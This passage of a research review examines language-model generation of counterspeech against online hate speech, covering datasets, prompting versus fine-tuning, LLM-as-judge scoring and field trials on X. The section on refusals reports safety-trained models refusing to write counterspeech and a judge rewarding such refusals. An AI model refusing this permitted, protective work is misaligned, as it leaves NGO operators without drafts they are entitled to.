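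*Counter with Evidence!* reports the opposite result. Its team used FactualCS, their new dataset of 4,784 pairs, most with replies by Gemini 2.0 Flash. They compared zero-shot prompting, five fixed examples, one retrieved example and fine-tuning. The retrieved example was the most similar pair in the training set, along with its supporting evidence. These are averages for versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

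| | Zero-shot | Five fixed examples | One retrieved example | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Toxicity | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| Category accuracy | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Factuality (Mistral and Qwen) | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

The factuality row leaves out Llama because its fine-tuned score equals its category accuracy to three decimal places. This is probably a copying error, since the same is true of three other fine-tuned models.

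Fine-tuned models score best in every row, but the measures favour them. Replies score higher on word overlap when they resemble Gemini's. For category accuracy, a model must name the kind of hate speech, such as "stereotype" or "misinformation", and then use the matching strategy. The zero-shot prompt lists the five categories without defining them, so a model can write a good reply and still fail on this measure. Fine-tuning on thousands of labelled texts teaches a model how the annotators distinguished the categories.

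The two studies' results are consistent if fine-tuning mainly makes a model sound like its training data. NGO operators often challenge a hateful user directly, whereas Gemini's replies are reliably courteous. This would explain why toxicity rose after fine-tuning on the operators' replies and fell after fine-tuning on Gemini's.

One retrieved example also did better than five fixed ones on most of these measures. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a similar pair often contains evidence that also suits the new text. But an NGO with a few hundred good pairs could easily copy the method, since it doesn't require training the language model.

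The team's own system, FIRE, uses two copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first analyses the hateful text, using similar examples from the training set. If the text makes a factual claim, the system searches the web. The second copy then writes the reply. Thirty people with relevant backgrounds preferred FIRE to the fine-tuned Llama in 86 to 93 per cent of comparisons, depending on the criterion. Fine-tuning is therefore not necessary for good results, but FIRE still needs the training data. It draws on all 3,912 training pairs, and its category accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.60 when the team removed the examples.

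### How small can a model be?

Muhammad and colleagues also paid 54 people to judge replies that the six small models wrote after seeing one example. The first three columns of figures are percentages of replies, and the last is each model's average diversity across all four methods.

| | Relevant and specific | Relevant but generic | Supports the hate speech | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 81.1 | 14.8 | 0.7 | 0.667 |
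| SmolLM, 1.7 billion | 47.8 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 47.0 | 45.6 | 0.4 | 0.702 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 37.8 | 43.0 | 4.4 | 0.679 |
| SmolLM, 135 million | 15.9 | 19.3 | 36.7 | 0.772 |
| SmolLM, 360 million | 8.5 | 27.8 | 17.0 | 0.745 |

Diversity scores alone are a poor basis for choosing a model. The two smallest models are useless for this task, yet they have the highest diversity scores because their nonsensical replies vary so much. The model with the highest score sided with the hateful user in more than a third of its replies. By far the most specific replies came from the model with the lowest diversity score.

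The raters agreed only weakly (a kappa of about 0.2), but the gap between the best and worst models is too large for that to matter much. Muhammad and colleagues suggest that larger models may not be necessary, but they did not test any, and the best model in their study was the largest. Their results do show that an NGO worried about sending posts to an outside company could get usable drafts from a model on its own computer.

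In the CrowdCounter experiments, a small model beat much larger ones on several measures. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5, DialoGPT, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on the crowdworkers' pairs. Flan-T5 and DialoGPT have about 250 million parameters each, while Llama 2 and Llama 3 have 7 and 8 billion. BLEURT is a trained measure of how close a reply is in meaning to the reference, and higher (less negative) scores are better.

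| | DialoGPT | Flan-T5 | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (METEOR) | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Similarity in meaning (BLEURT) | −0.75 | −0.94 | −0.75 | −0.67 |
| Novelty | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Diversity | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Language quality | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Recognisable as counterspeech | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Toxicity | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

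Flan-T5 did best on word overlap, diversity and language quality, while Llama 3 did best on novelty and similarity in meaning. DialoGPT's replies were the easiest for a classifier to recognise as counterspeech. A team would choose Flan-T5 to imitate the crowdworkers closely, or Llama 3 to get new wording.

This is weak evidence against large models in general. Saha and colleagues had to compress the Llama models to fit their hardware, which may have lowered the models' scores. They also fine-tuned all four models, so the experiment does not compare fine-tuning with prompting.

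### The first zero-shot study

Saha, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) were the first to examine zero-shot counterspeech closely, testing GPT-2, DialoGPT, Flan-T5 and ChatGPT in *On Zero-Shot Counterspeech Generation by LLMs*. Larger versions wrote replies that were 17 per cent better on two datasets, but toxicity rose by 25 per cent. Prompts that asked for a particular type of counterspeech helped every model.

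Later results do not support the finding that larger models are more toxic. In Muhammad and colleagues' tests, toxicity fell from 0.114 in the smallest SmolLM model to 0.068 in the largest. Developers now train most models to follow instructions and avoid abuse, which they did not do with older models such as GPT-2.

Humour has remained difficult for language models. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of harmful content and language models, reports that models in the zero-shot study struggled with humour and rhetorical replies. The CrowdCounter experiments used GPT-4 to check whether each reply used the requested strategy. It detected a question in 89 to 96 per cent of the replies meant to contain one, but humour in only 6 to 17 per cent of those meant to be funny, though it may have missed some jokes.

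### Too polite and too similar

*Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* compares GPT-4 with ordinary Twitter users. The dataset has 853 offensive comments on news articles, each with a reply that a user had posted. GPT-4 answered the same comments without being told which strategy to use. Crowdworkers labelled the replies, with these results for the main strategies:

| Percentage of replies | Twitter users | GPT-4 |
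|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 12.9 | 20.2 |
| Pointing out hypocrisy | 18.1 | 16.1 |
| Facts | 10.0 | 13.7 |
| Denouncing | 10.0 | 12.6 |
| Humour | 16.8 | 8.6 |
| Warning of consequences | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| Hostile tone | 16.0 | 6.9 |
| Counter-questions | 8.9 | 3.3 |

GPT-4 was polite by default. It used denouncing and fact correction only slightly more often than people did, although Bonaldi and colleagues had warned about denouncing by default. The strategy labels are rough, since annotators agreed only modestly, but the sample replies show the same politeness. Two of them could answer almost any post. One asks the user to keep the conversation "respectful and productive", and the other asks everyone to respect each other's differences.

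GPT-4's replies were also more than twice as long as people's (46 words against 19) and less diverse (0.62 against 0.90). Even so, 77 per cent of the raters said that GPT-4's reply would convince them more if they had written the offensive comment. Many of the human replies were insults, so they were easy to outperform.

Examples can make the replies more varied. The team gave GPT-3.5 the name of a strategy and between zero and ten examples of human replies:

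| Examples | Diversity | Recognisable as counterspeech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.088 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.090 |

Three examples gave nearly all the benefit. But the examples also made the replies harder to recognise as counterspeech and slightly more toxic, presumably because they came from Twitter users, who were often hostile. An NGO would do better to use a few varied replies written by its own operators.

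Adding the news article's headline helped less, raising GPT-4's diversity from 0.62 to 0.68. In one example the paper presents as an improvement, a comment accuses the Biden family of taking millions from China and Ukraine. The reply praises the user's "passion for politics" and asks for common ground, without mentioning the accusation.

Polite counterspeech can be harmful as well as dull if it sounds like agreement. One of the five fixed examples in *Counter with Evidence!* answers a man who threatens war if women do not submit. The reply begins "I understand your frustration" and suggests open communication, so a model that imitates it will produce replies that express sympathy with threats.

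In *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, Schmidt and Koch (2026) built a browser tool in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model suggests three replies, based on the user's own ideas and five similar pairs from Multi-Target CONAN. Ten people tried it. Raters scored the finished replies higher for empathy than those the same people had written alone, at 3.98 against 3.11 out of 5. But several of the writers called the suggestions generic, and some had asked for sarcasm or judgement and not received it. One responded "No, I don't understand" to the phrase "I understand where you're coming from."

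Schmidt and Koch's prompt is partly responsible, because it required empathy even against the user's wishes and gave the retrieved examples the lowest priority. The study therefore shows that some people dislike compulsory empathy, but it cannot show whether retrieved examples help.

Readers may also notice that a machine wrote the reply, and a hateful user who suspects this has an easy reason to ignore the argument. *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* describes a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, who found systematic language differences between human and AI-generated counterspeech that both classifiers and people could detect. The paper also cites 2025 work by Ngueajio and colleagues in which model replies were often too long and hard to read.

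### Replies that miss the claim

A reply can also be generic because it does not address the hateful text's claims. Damo and colleagues, who made replies more specific by using stereotype labels, used a separate model to estimate how likely each reply was to contradict the hateful text or agree with it. When Llama was given only the text, its English replies had an average probability of 15 per cent for contradiction and 23 per cent for agreement. For its Italian replies, the averages were 10 and 45 per cent.

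Llama was probably not endorsing hate speech that often, because this kind of check can easily misclassify a reply that repeats an accusation in order to reject it. When the prompt also included the stereotype and its labels, contradiction rose to 49 per cent in English and 35 per cent in Italian, and agreement fell to 7 and 14 per cent respectively. The extra information evidently led Llama to argue against the claim more openly.

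### Refusals and safety training

Safety-trained models may refuse to write counterspeech because they treat the hateful text in the prompt as a request for more. In Muhammad and colleagues' tests, the smaller Llama model refused 10.1 per cent of the time and the larger one 4.5 per cent, with messages such as "I cannot generate harmful content". The other models rarely refused. Without the refusals, the smaller Llama had the best composite score of the six models.

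Muhammad and colleagues, citing *Is Safer Better?*, a 2024 study of safety guardrails and argument strength, say that refusals can reduce the quality and variety of counterspeech. Their own results are mixed. The larger Llama refused fairly often but still wrote the most specific replies, while the SmolLM models rarely refused and were the most likely to support the hate speech. These models differ in much more than safety training, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. Comparing versions of one model with and without the training would be a better test.

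Refusals are at least easy to spot. An operator can simply try another model, whereas a timid argument may go unnoticed.

### Retrieving evidence

Models can also invent facts, but it is hard to say how often. *Counter with Evidence!* uses a zero-shot prompt that tells models to supply their own evidence without looking anything up, which encourages them to invent it. Another model then checks whether the claims in each reply agree with the researchers' stored evidence. Mistral scored 0.47 and Qwen 0.63. Invention does not explain all the lost points, because a true claim also loses points if the stored evidence does not support it.

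Retrieval gives the model real sources to work from. *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* uses 32,792 documents from the United Nations and the European Union, divided into about 3.2 million passages. For each hateful text, a program finds the three passages closest in meaning. A language model summarises them, then uses the summaries to write a reply of at most two sentences.

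When the team gave GPT-4o mini the full passages instead of summaries, its replies were about three times as long, and two language-model judges rated their grammar at 3.2 out of 5, compared with 5 with the summaries.

These are the volunteers' ratings with and without retrieval:

| | Effective: no evidence | Effective: with evidence | Factuality (1–3): no evidence | Factuality (1–3): with evidence |
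|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 73% | 1.89 | 2.41 |
| Llama | 66% | 76% | 2.14 | 2.50 |
| Command-R | 46% | 66% | 1.85 | 2.25 |
| Mistral | 42% | 60% | 1.77 | 2.16 |

Every model improved with retrieved evidence, and the volunteers chose a reply that used it as the best of the nine 72 per cent of the time. Relevance hardly changed, so the gain came mainly from adding facts. The wording also became more varied, with the share of distinct word pairs rising from 10 to 15 per cent for GPT-4o mini and from 11 to 19 per cent for Mistral.

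Without evidence, volunteers from targeted groups judged 43 per cent of the replies effective, compared with 53 per cent for the other volunteers. With evidence, the figures were 68 and 71 per cent. But the team counted volunteers as targeted if they belonged to any group attacked in the test, so a woman counted even when she rated a reply defending migrants. Half of the 26 volunteers were women, and nobody reported being Jewish.

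The ratings also cannot show that the added facts were true, since volunteers may trust a reply that sounds official. An automatic check found few contradictions between the replies and the retrieved passages, but it gave an average probability of 56 to 68 per cent that the passages neither supported nor contradicted a reply. Invented details could therefore still be common.

Retrieval also reduces the need for paired examples but requires relevant documents, which can be scarce too. The UN collection has 8,040 documents about women but only 178 about Jews and 164 about LGBT+ people. Reports by international bodies may also contain little about new rumours.

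FIRE searches the web instead, which helps with recent claims. Its factuality score was 0.83 without the search and 0.97 with it. The score measures agreement with stored evidence, so a system that looks up similar evidence has an advantage over one that relies on memory. In a manual check of 100 search results, 92 came from institutions or mainstream sources.

A reply can draw on good sources and still argue badly. In response to the claim that no Muslims are compatible with Western society, FIRE cites London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, as a Muslim who "has integrated into Western societies". Khan was born in London, so this defence of him treats him as an outsider, a flaw that a factuality score would not detect.

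### From 500 examples to 4,784

FactualCS shows how current models can produce a large dataset from a small amount of human writing. The team behind *Counter with Evidence!* took hateful texts from four existing collections. Six volunteers, all with backgrounds in language technology, sorted them into five categories, each with its own kind of reply:

| Category | Texts | Intended reply |
|---|---|---|
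| Stereotype | 1,570 | Counterexamples and a different way of seeing the group |
| Hatred without a factual claim | 1,297 | Empathy and an appeal to social norms |
| Dehumanising language | 1,124 | A reminder of moral, legal and social norms |
| Misinformation | 581 | Facts from reliable sources |
| Conspiracy theory | 212 | An explanation of how the theory misleads |

The volunteers first labelled 500 texts separately, discussed their disagreements, and wrote replies that became the gold standard. For the remaining texts, they chose the category, target and search query by hand, explained their choices and collected any evidence. The team then gave Gemini the labels, the evidence and some of the 500 examples, and it wrote the replies. If the total includes the 500, as it appears to, Gemini wrote about 4,284 replies, or 90 per cent.

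People therefore labelled every text but checked only a random sample of Gemini's replies, for appropriateness, accuracy and persuasiveness. The paper does not give the size of the sample or the share of replies that passed. Instead, it cites the six volunteers' agreement with each other, with scores of about 0.9, as a sign of quality, although they could also have agreed that a reply was bad. In Multi-Target CONAN, by contrast, people read every draft that GPT-2 produced and corrected or discarded most of them.

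The high agreement scores for the labels are also less impressive than they look, because the volunteers reached them after settling on shared rules. At first they disagreed substantially, especially about where a stereotype ends and misinformation begins. Shared rules are a sensible way to make labels consistent, but people outside the group might draw the lines differently.

The test set has the same weakness as the training set. If the 500 human replies are spread evenly, people wrote only about 50 of the 489 test replies. A high word-overlap score therefore mostly means that a model's replies resemble those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, including any vague or mistaken ones that the sample missed.

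Making replies easier to produce did not fill the old gaps in coverage, because the hateful texts came from existing collections. Immigrants are the target of 837 texts and disabled people of only 120, or 2.5 per cent of the dataset, which is a smaller share than in Multi-Target CONAN five years earlier.

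## Reused datasets and automatic scoring

Researchers reuse the same few counterspeech datasets, chiefly CONAN and its descendants, and often score the results automatically. Both practices save time, but they make it hard to tell how good newer models are. People sometimes prefer a model's replies to those in the dataset, so similarity to the dataset is a poor measure of quality. Language models can score replies instead, but their scores for individual replies often differ from people's ratings.

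### What 74 studies used

For their review, Dinkar and colleagues searched DBLP, a computer science bibliography, in March 2025 using 11 terms, such as "counterspeech" and "counter narrative". They kept studies that collected human-written counterspeech, analysed counterspeech on social media or generated it automatically, and excluded surveys. Two team members selected the studies and a third checked their selection, leaving 74. The review appeared at LREC, a conference on language resources, in May 2026.

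Close to half of the 74 studies took hateful texts or replies from an existing dataset. Of those, 66 per cent used a version of CONAN, which is about 24 studies, or a third of the total. The team had trouble telling which studies shared data, because the same dataset goes by different names in different papers.

The figures exclude work published since the search, but researchers have kept reusing datasets. For example, in *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation*, Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2026) hired five computer science students to label 2,728 replies from the Multi-Target CONAN project.

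In these papers, "expert" can mean an academic in computing or linguistics, as well as an NGO worker or professional translator. In 26 of the studies that Dinkar and colleagues reviewed, the authors or other academics labelled or judged the counterspeech. Agreement with "experts" in a paper may therefore be agreement with students.

### From Multi-Target CONAN to IntentCONAN

In *Counterspeeches up my Sleeve!*, Gupta and colleagues (2023) used the hateful texts from Multi-Target CONAN to build IntentCONAN. It has 6,831 replies sorted by five strategies, which they call "intents": informative, denouncing, question, positive and humour. At least 1,828 of the replies must be new, because Multi-Target CONAN has only 5,003 pairs. Dinkar and colleagues say academics wrote the new replies, but Saha and colleagues describe IntentCONAN as a relabelling of the old ones.

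*Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF* (2024) introduced IntentCONANv2, which has 13,952 replies to 3,488 hateful texts, or four each. In *CSEval*, Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2025) sampled about 2,000 hateful texts from IntentCONAN and collected ratings of replies to them. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (November 2026) used 1,400 of the human-written replies in CSEval to test language models as judges. They traced the hateful texts to their sources and matched 964 items to IntentCONANv2 and 323 to Multi-Target CONAN.

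Saha and colleagues wanted to use IntentCONAN in their CrowdCounter experiments, but the data were missing from the repository named in the IntentCONAN paper, and nobody answered their emails. Hengle and colleagues, whose team includes two of IntentCONAN's authors, describe the dataset as publicly available, so it may have gone online in the meantime.

The different names can also hide an overlap between training and test data. If a researcher trains a model on Multi-Target CONAN and tests it on IntentCONAN, the training data will already include hateful texts from the test, some with the same replies that serve as correct answers.

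### A ceiling, old facts and contamination

Dinkar and colleagues warn that constantly reusing datasets can cap measured performance. If a model is scored on how closely its replies match those in the dataset, writing better replies than the dataset's won't raise its score and may lower it.

Some models may already write replies as good as those in the datasets used to score them. In *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2024), two people rated replies to ten hateful texts from CONAN. The dataset's own replies averaged 3.50 out of 5. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model given only an instruction and the hateful text, averaged 4.25. Scoring by similarity to the dataset would give full marks to a model that reproduced its replies exactly, even though these raters gave those replies an average of only 3.50.

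The raters for CSEval were much harsher. In the set that Alali and colleagues used, 95 per cent of the human-written replies scored 1 or 2 out of 5 for coherence, which covers how well a reply argues against the prejudice. Half got the lowest mark for suitableness, meaning whether someone could post the reply unedited. The low marks may reflect strict raters as much as poor replies, but they are still a reason not to treat the replies as model answers.

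Replies also go out of date. CONAN appeared in 2019, so none of its replies can address claims about the Covid-19 pandemic. One reply in Multi-Target CONAN includes the claim that hate crimes against queer people have almost doubled since 2014. A model that repeats this sentence today will match the dataset exactly, whether or not the figure is still correct.

Another problem is contamination, where a model's training data includes the test items. CONAN and Multi-Target CONAN are older than most large language models and free to download, so developers may have trained on them. A model could then reproduce a memorised reply, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it handles new posts. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually cannot check. Dinkar and colleagues call this risk speculative and ask for more research.

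Some indirect evidence suggests that models aren't simply reciting replies they have memorised. The replies that Muhammad and colleagues got from small models without examples scored high on novelty, so few of the sentences can have been copied. But larger models usually memorise more, and a model could benefit from having seen an accusation without repeating the reply word for word. Researchers could test for memorisation by giving a model the first half of a dataset reply and counting how often it completes the rest exactly, using replies written after the model's training ended as a comparison.

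### Two good replies with no words in common

Even without contamination, comparing a reply with a reference answer can give the wrong result. Suppose a hateful post says "Migrants are all lazy", and the only reference reply is "Most newcomers work and pay taxes." ROUGE-L would score two other replies as follows:

| Reply | Words shared with the reference | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| My Syrian dentist starts at seven every morning | 0 of 8 | 0 |
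| Most newcomers avoid work and taxes | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |

The first reply is a good answer to a claim about all migrants, but the second gets the high score even though it agrees with the hateful post.

More references help only if one of them makes the same argument as the reply being scored. Multi-Target CONAN averages 1.35 replies per hateful text, so most texts have just one. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, can score "newcomers" and "immigrants" as similar. It would probably still give the dentist reply a lower score, because working hours and taxes are different arguments. None of these measures takes the hateful text into account, so they cannot penalise a reply for answering the wrong accusation.

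Word overlap works somewhat better for scoring a model fine-tuned on the same dataset, since that model learns to write like the references. It is least suitable for comparing a fine-tuned model with a general-purpose one, a comparison many researchers now want to make.

### Asking a language model to judge

A language-model judge scores a reply alongside the hateful text it answers, without needing a reference. *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models* describes judges that give one to five stars for each of five qualities based on NGO guidelines: specificity, opposition to the hateful text, relatedness, toxicity and fluency. The team compared the stars with crowdworkers' ratings of 180 pairs.

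Hengle and colleagues had five "experts" score 7,926 replies from five models for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitableness. The experts were in their twenties and had published papers or written final-year theses on hate speech and counterspeech. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.473 in the first round and 0.681 in the second. They disagreed most about suitableness.

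The team also tried to make the judge score more like their raters. A language model drafted scoring instructions from rated examples, and the team kept the instructions that produced scores best matching the human ratings. They then showed the model its three worst mistakes and asked it to revise the instructions. This raised GPT-4's average correlation with the raters from 0.43 with a simple prompt to 0.58.

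The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For CSEval, the judges used the revised instructions.

| Scoring method | CSEval, average of four qualities | Multi-aspect framework, average of five qualities |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | −0.07 | −0.19 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | −0.11 |
| BERTScore | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| Llama 3 as judge | 0.28 | – |
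| Mistral as judge | 0.34 | – |
| Vicuna as judge | – | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The CSEval averages slightly understate ROUGE-L's performance. Lower aggressiveness is better, so a useful measure of similarity to polite references should correlate negatively with it, as ROUGE-L does (−0.16). Reversing the sign of that correlation raises ROUGE-L's average from 0.15 to 0.23, which is still far below GPT-4's average but only just below Llama 3's.

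The high correlations for the multi-aspect framework also call for some caution. The 180 pairs mix awkward replies from DialoGPT with fluent ones from ChatGPT and Vicuna, and a judge can get a high correlation largely by telling the two kinds apart. The judges agreed less well with human raters on Vicuna's replies alone, and the human ratings of ChatGPT's replies were too similar for the correlations to mean much. Researchers now mostly need to choose between fluent replies, and the evidence for the judges is weakest on that task.

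### What judges get wrong

Some errors come from asking for a single overall score. One reply in the multi-aspect test defended immigrants by appealing to diversity and basic human rights. Crowdworkers gave it four stars, but Vicuna gave it one, with a warning that it might escalate the exchange. When Vicuna scored each quality separately, it gave the same reply five stars each for opposition and lack of toxicity, and one for specificity, which is fair because the reply is quite general.

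Judges may also favour writing like their own. GPT-4 often scored Vicuna's replies lower than the crowdworkers did, and the team suspects this was because the replies differed from what GPT-4 would write.

Zubiaga and colleagues compared systems in a tournament instead of giving them absolute scores. In each match, JudgeLM, a model trained on GPT-4's judgements, compared two replies to the same hateful text. The better reply earned one point, and tied replies earned half a point each. The nine competitors were four models, each with and without fine-tuning, and the dataset's own replies. People also judged all 720 matches for 20 hateful texts. The figures below are percentages of all points, and a competitor that won every match would get 22.2%.

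| | People | JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, prompted | 18.0 | 20.2 |
| Dataset's own replies | 17.6 | 9.0 |
| Mistral Instruct, prompted | 14.8 | 16.1 |
| Zephyr, fine-tuned | 11.6 | 13.3 |
| Mistral base model, prompted | 10.8 | 9.1 |
| Mistral base model, fine-tuned | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Mistral Instruct, fine-tuned | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat, prompted | 7.3 | 11.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat, fine-tuned | 3.4 | 4.1 |

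JudgeLM gave the dataset's replies about half the points that people did. Zubiaga and colleagues think this is because JudgeLM favoured long, detailed replies, while people preferred short and direct ones. It also rewarded replies that sounded factual, though it couldn't check whether they were true. Llama 2 Chat scored too highly because it often refused the task, and JudgeLM tended to reward apologies for being unable to help, which are no use to an operator.

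The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between JudgeLM and people, compared with 0.50 for BERTScore, the best of the traditional measures. However, it lists the dataset's replies as third in JudgeLM's ranking, but their JudgeLM score places them sixth. The scores seem right, since they add up to 100 and reproduce another correlation in the paper. Correcting the ranks lowers the correlation from 0.88 to 0.70. With only nine competitors, the 95 per cent interval around 0.70 runs from about 0.07 to 0.93, so JudgeLM's advantage over BERTScore is uncertain.

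Teams can also optimise their entries for a known judge. JudgeLM was the judge in the 2025 shared task on multilingual counterspeech. One entry, *CODEOFCONDUCT at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation* (2025), repeatedly altered and rescored its drafts, then used JudgeLM to choose the best ones. A high score for such an entry partly reflects how well it fits JudgeLM's scoring patterns, including any bias towards longer text.

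### Judges that agree with each other

In the most demanding test of models as judges, Alali and colleagues had 12 open-weight models, with 7 to 141 billion parameters, score the human-written replies from CSEval and compared the models' scores with the human ratings. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa and gave partial credit for near misses when models scored single replies.

The best kappa for single replies was 0.19, from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on coherence. When the same model chose the better of two replies to one hateful text, it reached 0.25. Scoring the two replies separately and comparing the scores worked better, at 0.35. On suitableness, the quality that matters most to an operator deciding whether to post a draft, no model beat chance at scoring single replies or at choosing between two replies to the same text.

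The models agreed with each other much more than with the human raters. Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2, another open model, reached a kappa of 0.76 on which of two replies was more coherent, while OLMo 2 and the human raters reached 0.21. Several model judges can therefore make the same mistakes, so adding more of them will not necessarily help.

This weakens one safeguard in the work on stereotypes by Damo and colleagues. Two of their judges, Llama and Ministral, had also written replies in the experiments, so they added Qwen, which had written none, as a third judge and checked that all three agreed. Native speakers also rated Ministral's replies, and their ratings are better evidence for the method.

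The test by Alali and colleagues probably understates how well a good model can judge replies. Four of the 12 models gave every reply the lowest score in 47 of their 48 set-ups. This may be because the team made all the models answer with only a number or label, even when the prompt contained steps to reason through. The human ratings were also bunched at the bottom of the scale, which makes a high kappa difficult. The team left out closed models, although one of these, GPT-4, had done much better than open models in CSEval. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better still, but researchers would first have to check their scores against human ratings.

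### Checking the ranking

A scoring method can misjudge individual replies and still rank models correctly, if its mistakes affect all the models equally. Zheng and colleagues tested this with classifiers that detect which strategy a reply uses. Six language models wrote replies with and without a requested strategy. Two doctoral students labelled 100 replies from each model, and the team compared the students' ranking of the models with the classifiers' ranking.

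F1, the usual accuracy score, was a poor guide to how well a classifier's ranking of the models matched the students'. The classifier for pointing out hypocrisy had an F1 of only 0.64 but put just one pair of models in the wrong order. The classifier for empathy had an F1 of 0.81, as good as the average human annotator, but its ranking did not reliably match the students'. For denouncing, the classifier's ranking was almost identical to the students'.

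A team can therefore compare models with an imperfect scorer, provided it first checks the scorer's ranking for each quality it cares about. In this study, the check took 600 labelled replies per strategy. That is a lot of work for a single experiment, but a team that tests many versions of its models could reuse the classifier.

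## Trials with social media users and NGO staff

Few experiments have measured what happens after someone posts model-written counterspeech, which cannot be inferred from high ratings for the replies. A large experiment on X found no benefit from having a model tailor its replies to each hateful post. A fixed warning, which needs no model or training data, did slightly better. Tools that help people write replies have been better received, but nobody has shown that the replies written with them reduce hate speech.

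### Replies written by people

The usual benchmark is a field experiment by Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*. They randomly assigned 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had sent xenophobic or racist messages to receive an empathetic reply, a warning of consequences, a joke or no reply. Empathetic replies increased deletions of the original message by 0.2 standard deviations and reduced new xenophobic posts over the next four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations. Jokes and warnings had no consistent effect.

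These effects are small. If 7 per cent of users would delete a post without any reply, the standard deviation of that yes-or-no outcome is √(0.07 × 0.93) ≈ 0.26, so a rise of 0.2 standard deviations is about five percentage points. The effect on new posts is half as large, at 0.1 standard deviations, which is close to the smallest effect detectable with four groups of about 340 people. However, the analysis counted everyone assigned to a reply, including people who may never have read it, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

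### Model-written replies on X

In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) used a similar design to test a model. In June and July 2024, they searched X for slurs and for words such as "Muslim", "Nazi" and "parasite", then checked by hand which posts were hateful. They left out likely bots, verified organisations and people who rarely posted, and randomly assigned the remaining 2,778 users to five groups.

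One group got no reply. Two groups got a fixed, human-written message that either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences. For the last two groups, Meta's Llama 3 70B used the same two strategies to write a reply of 30 to 40 words tailored to the user's post. All the replies came from accounts with unisex English names. The team had made these accounts look like those of ordinary users by posting about things like sunsets.

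Two weeks later, the team checked whether each user had deleted the post. They also collected up to 100 of the user's posts from those two weeks, used a classifier to count the hateful ones, and compared their toxicity with that of earlier posts. The team excluded 114 users, mostly because their accounts had been suspended or made private, which left 2,664.

| | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in two weeks | Change in toxicity |
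|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Fixed empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Fixed warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Tailored warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

After adjusting for users' earlier behaviour, the team found that fixed warnings reduced hateful posts by 1.03 per user, or about 11 per cent (p = 0.022). No other kind of reply was significantly better than no reply on any outcome. Users who got tailored empathetic replies were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post than users who got no reply (p = 0.035).

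The tailored replies also did worse than fixed ones in two of the direct comparisons. Users posted 0.84 more hateful messages after a tailored warning than after a fixed one (p = 0.032), and toxicity rose by 2.8 points more after tailored empathy than after fixed empathy (p = 0.048).

Bär and colleagues conclude that model-written replies are ineffective and may backfire, but the evidence for backfiring is weak. Of the 18 comparisons in the main analysis, four have p-values below 0.05, and about one would be expected by chance. None of the four would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. Users also posted about as much hate after a tailored warning as after no reply, so tailored warnings look harmful only when compared with fixed ones. Deletions fell after both kinds of empathetic reply, including the kind written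 by people. The same caution applies to the good result for fixed warnings.

It is also too early to conclude that tailored replies have no effect. In the trial by Bär and colleagues, which had about 530 users per group, a simple comparison would detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations only about 37 per cent of the time. Adjusting for earlier behaviour raises that chance, though probably not enough to rule out an effect as small as the one from 2021. Bär and colleagues nevertheless think their sample was large enough to find small benefits, because it was larger than those in earlier trials.

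The experiment also cannot separate the effect of tailoring from that of authorship, because people wrote all the fixed replies and Llama wrote all the tailored ones. The content differed too. A typical fixed warning tells users to protect their own future because "the internet has a long memory", while the tailored warnings first explain why the post is harmful, which a user could easily take as an accusation. Some of the posts were not hate speech in the usual sense. One called Joe Biden a Nazi, and Llama wrote that this was disrespectful to people who had suffered under the Nazi regime.

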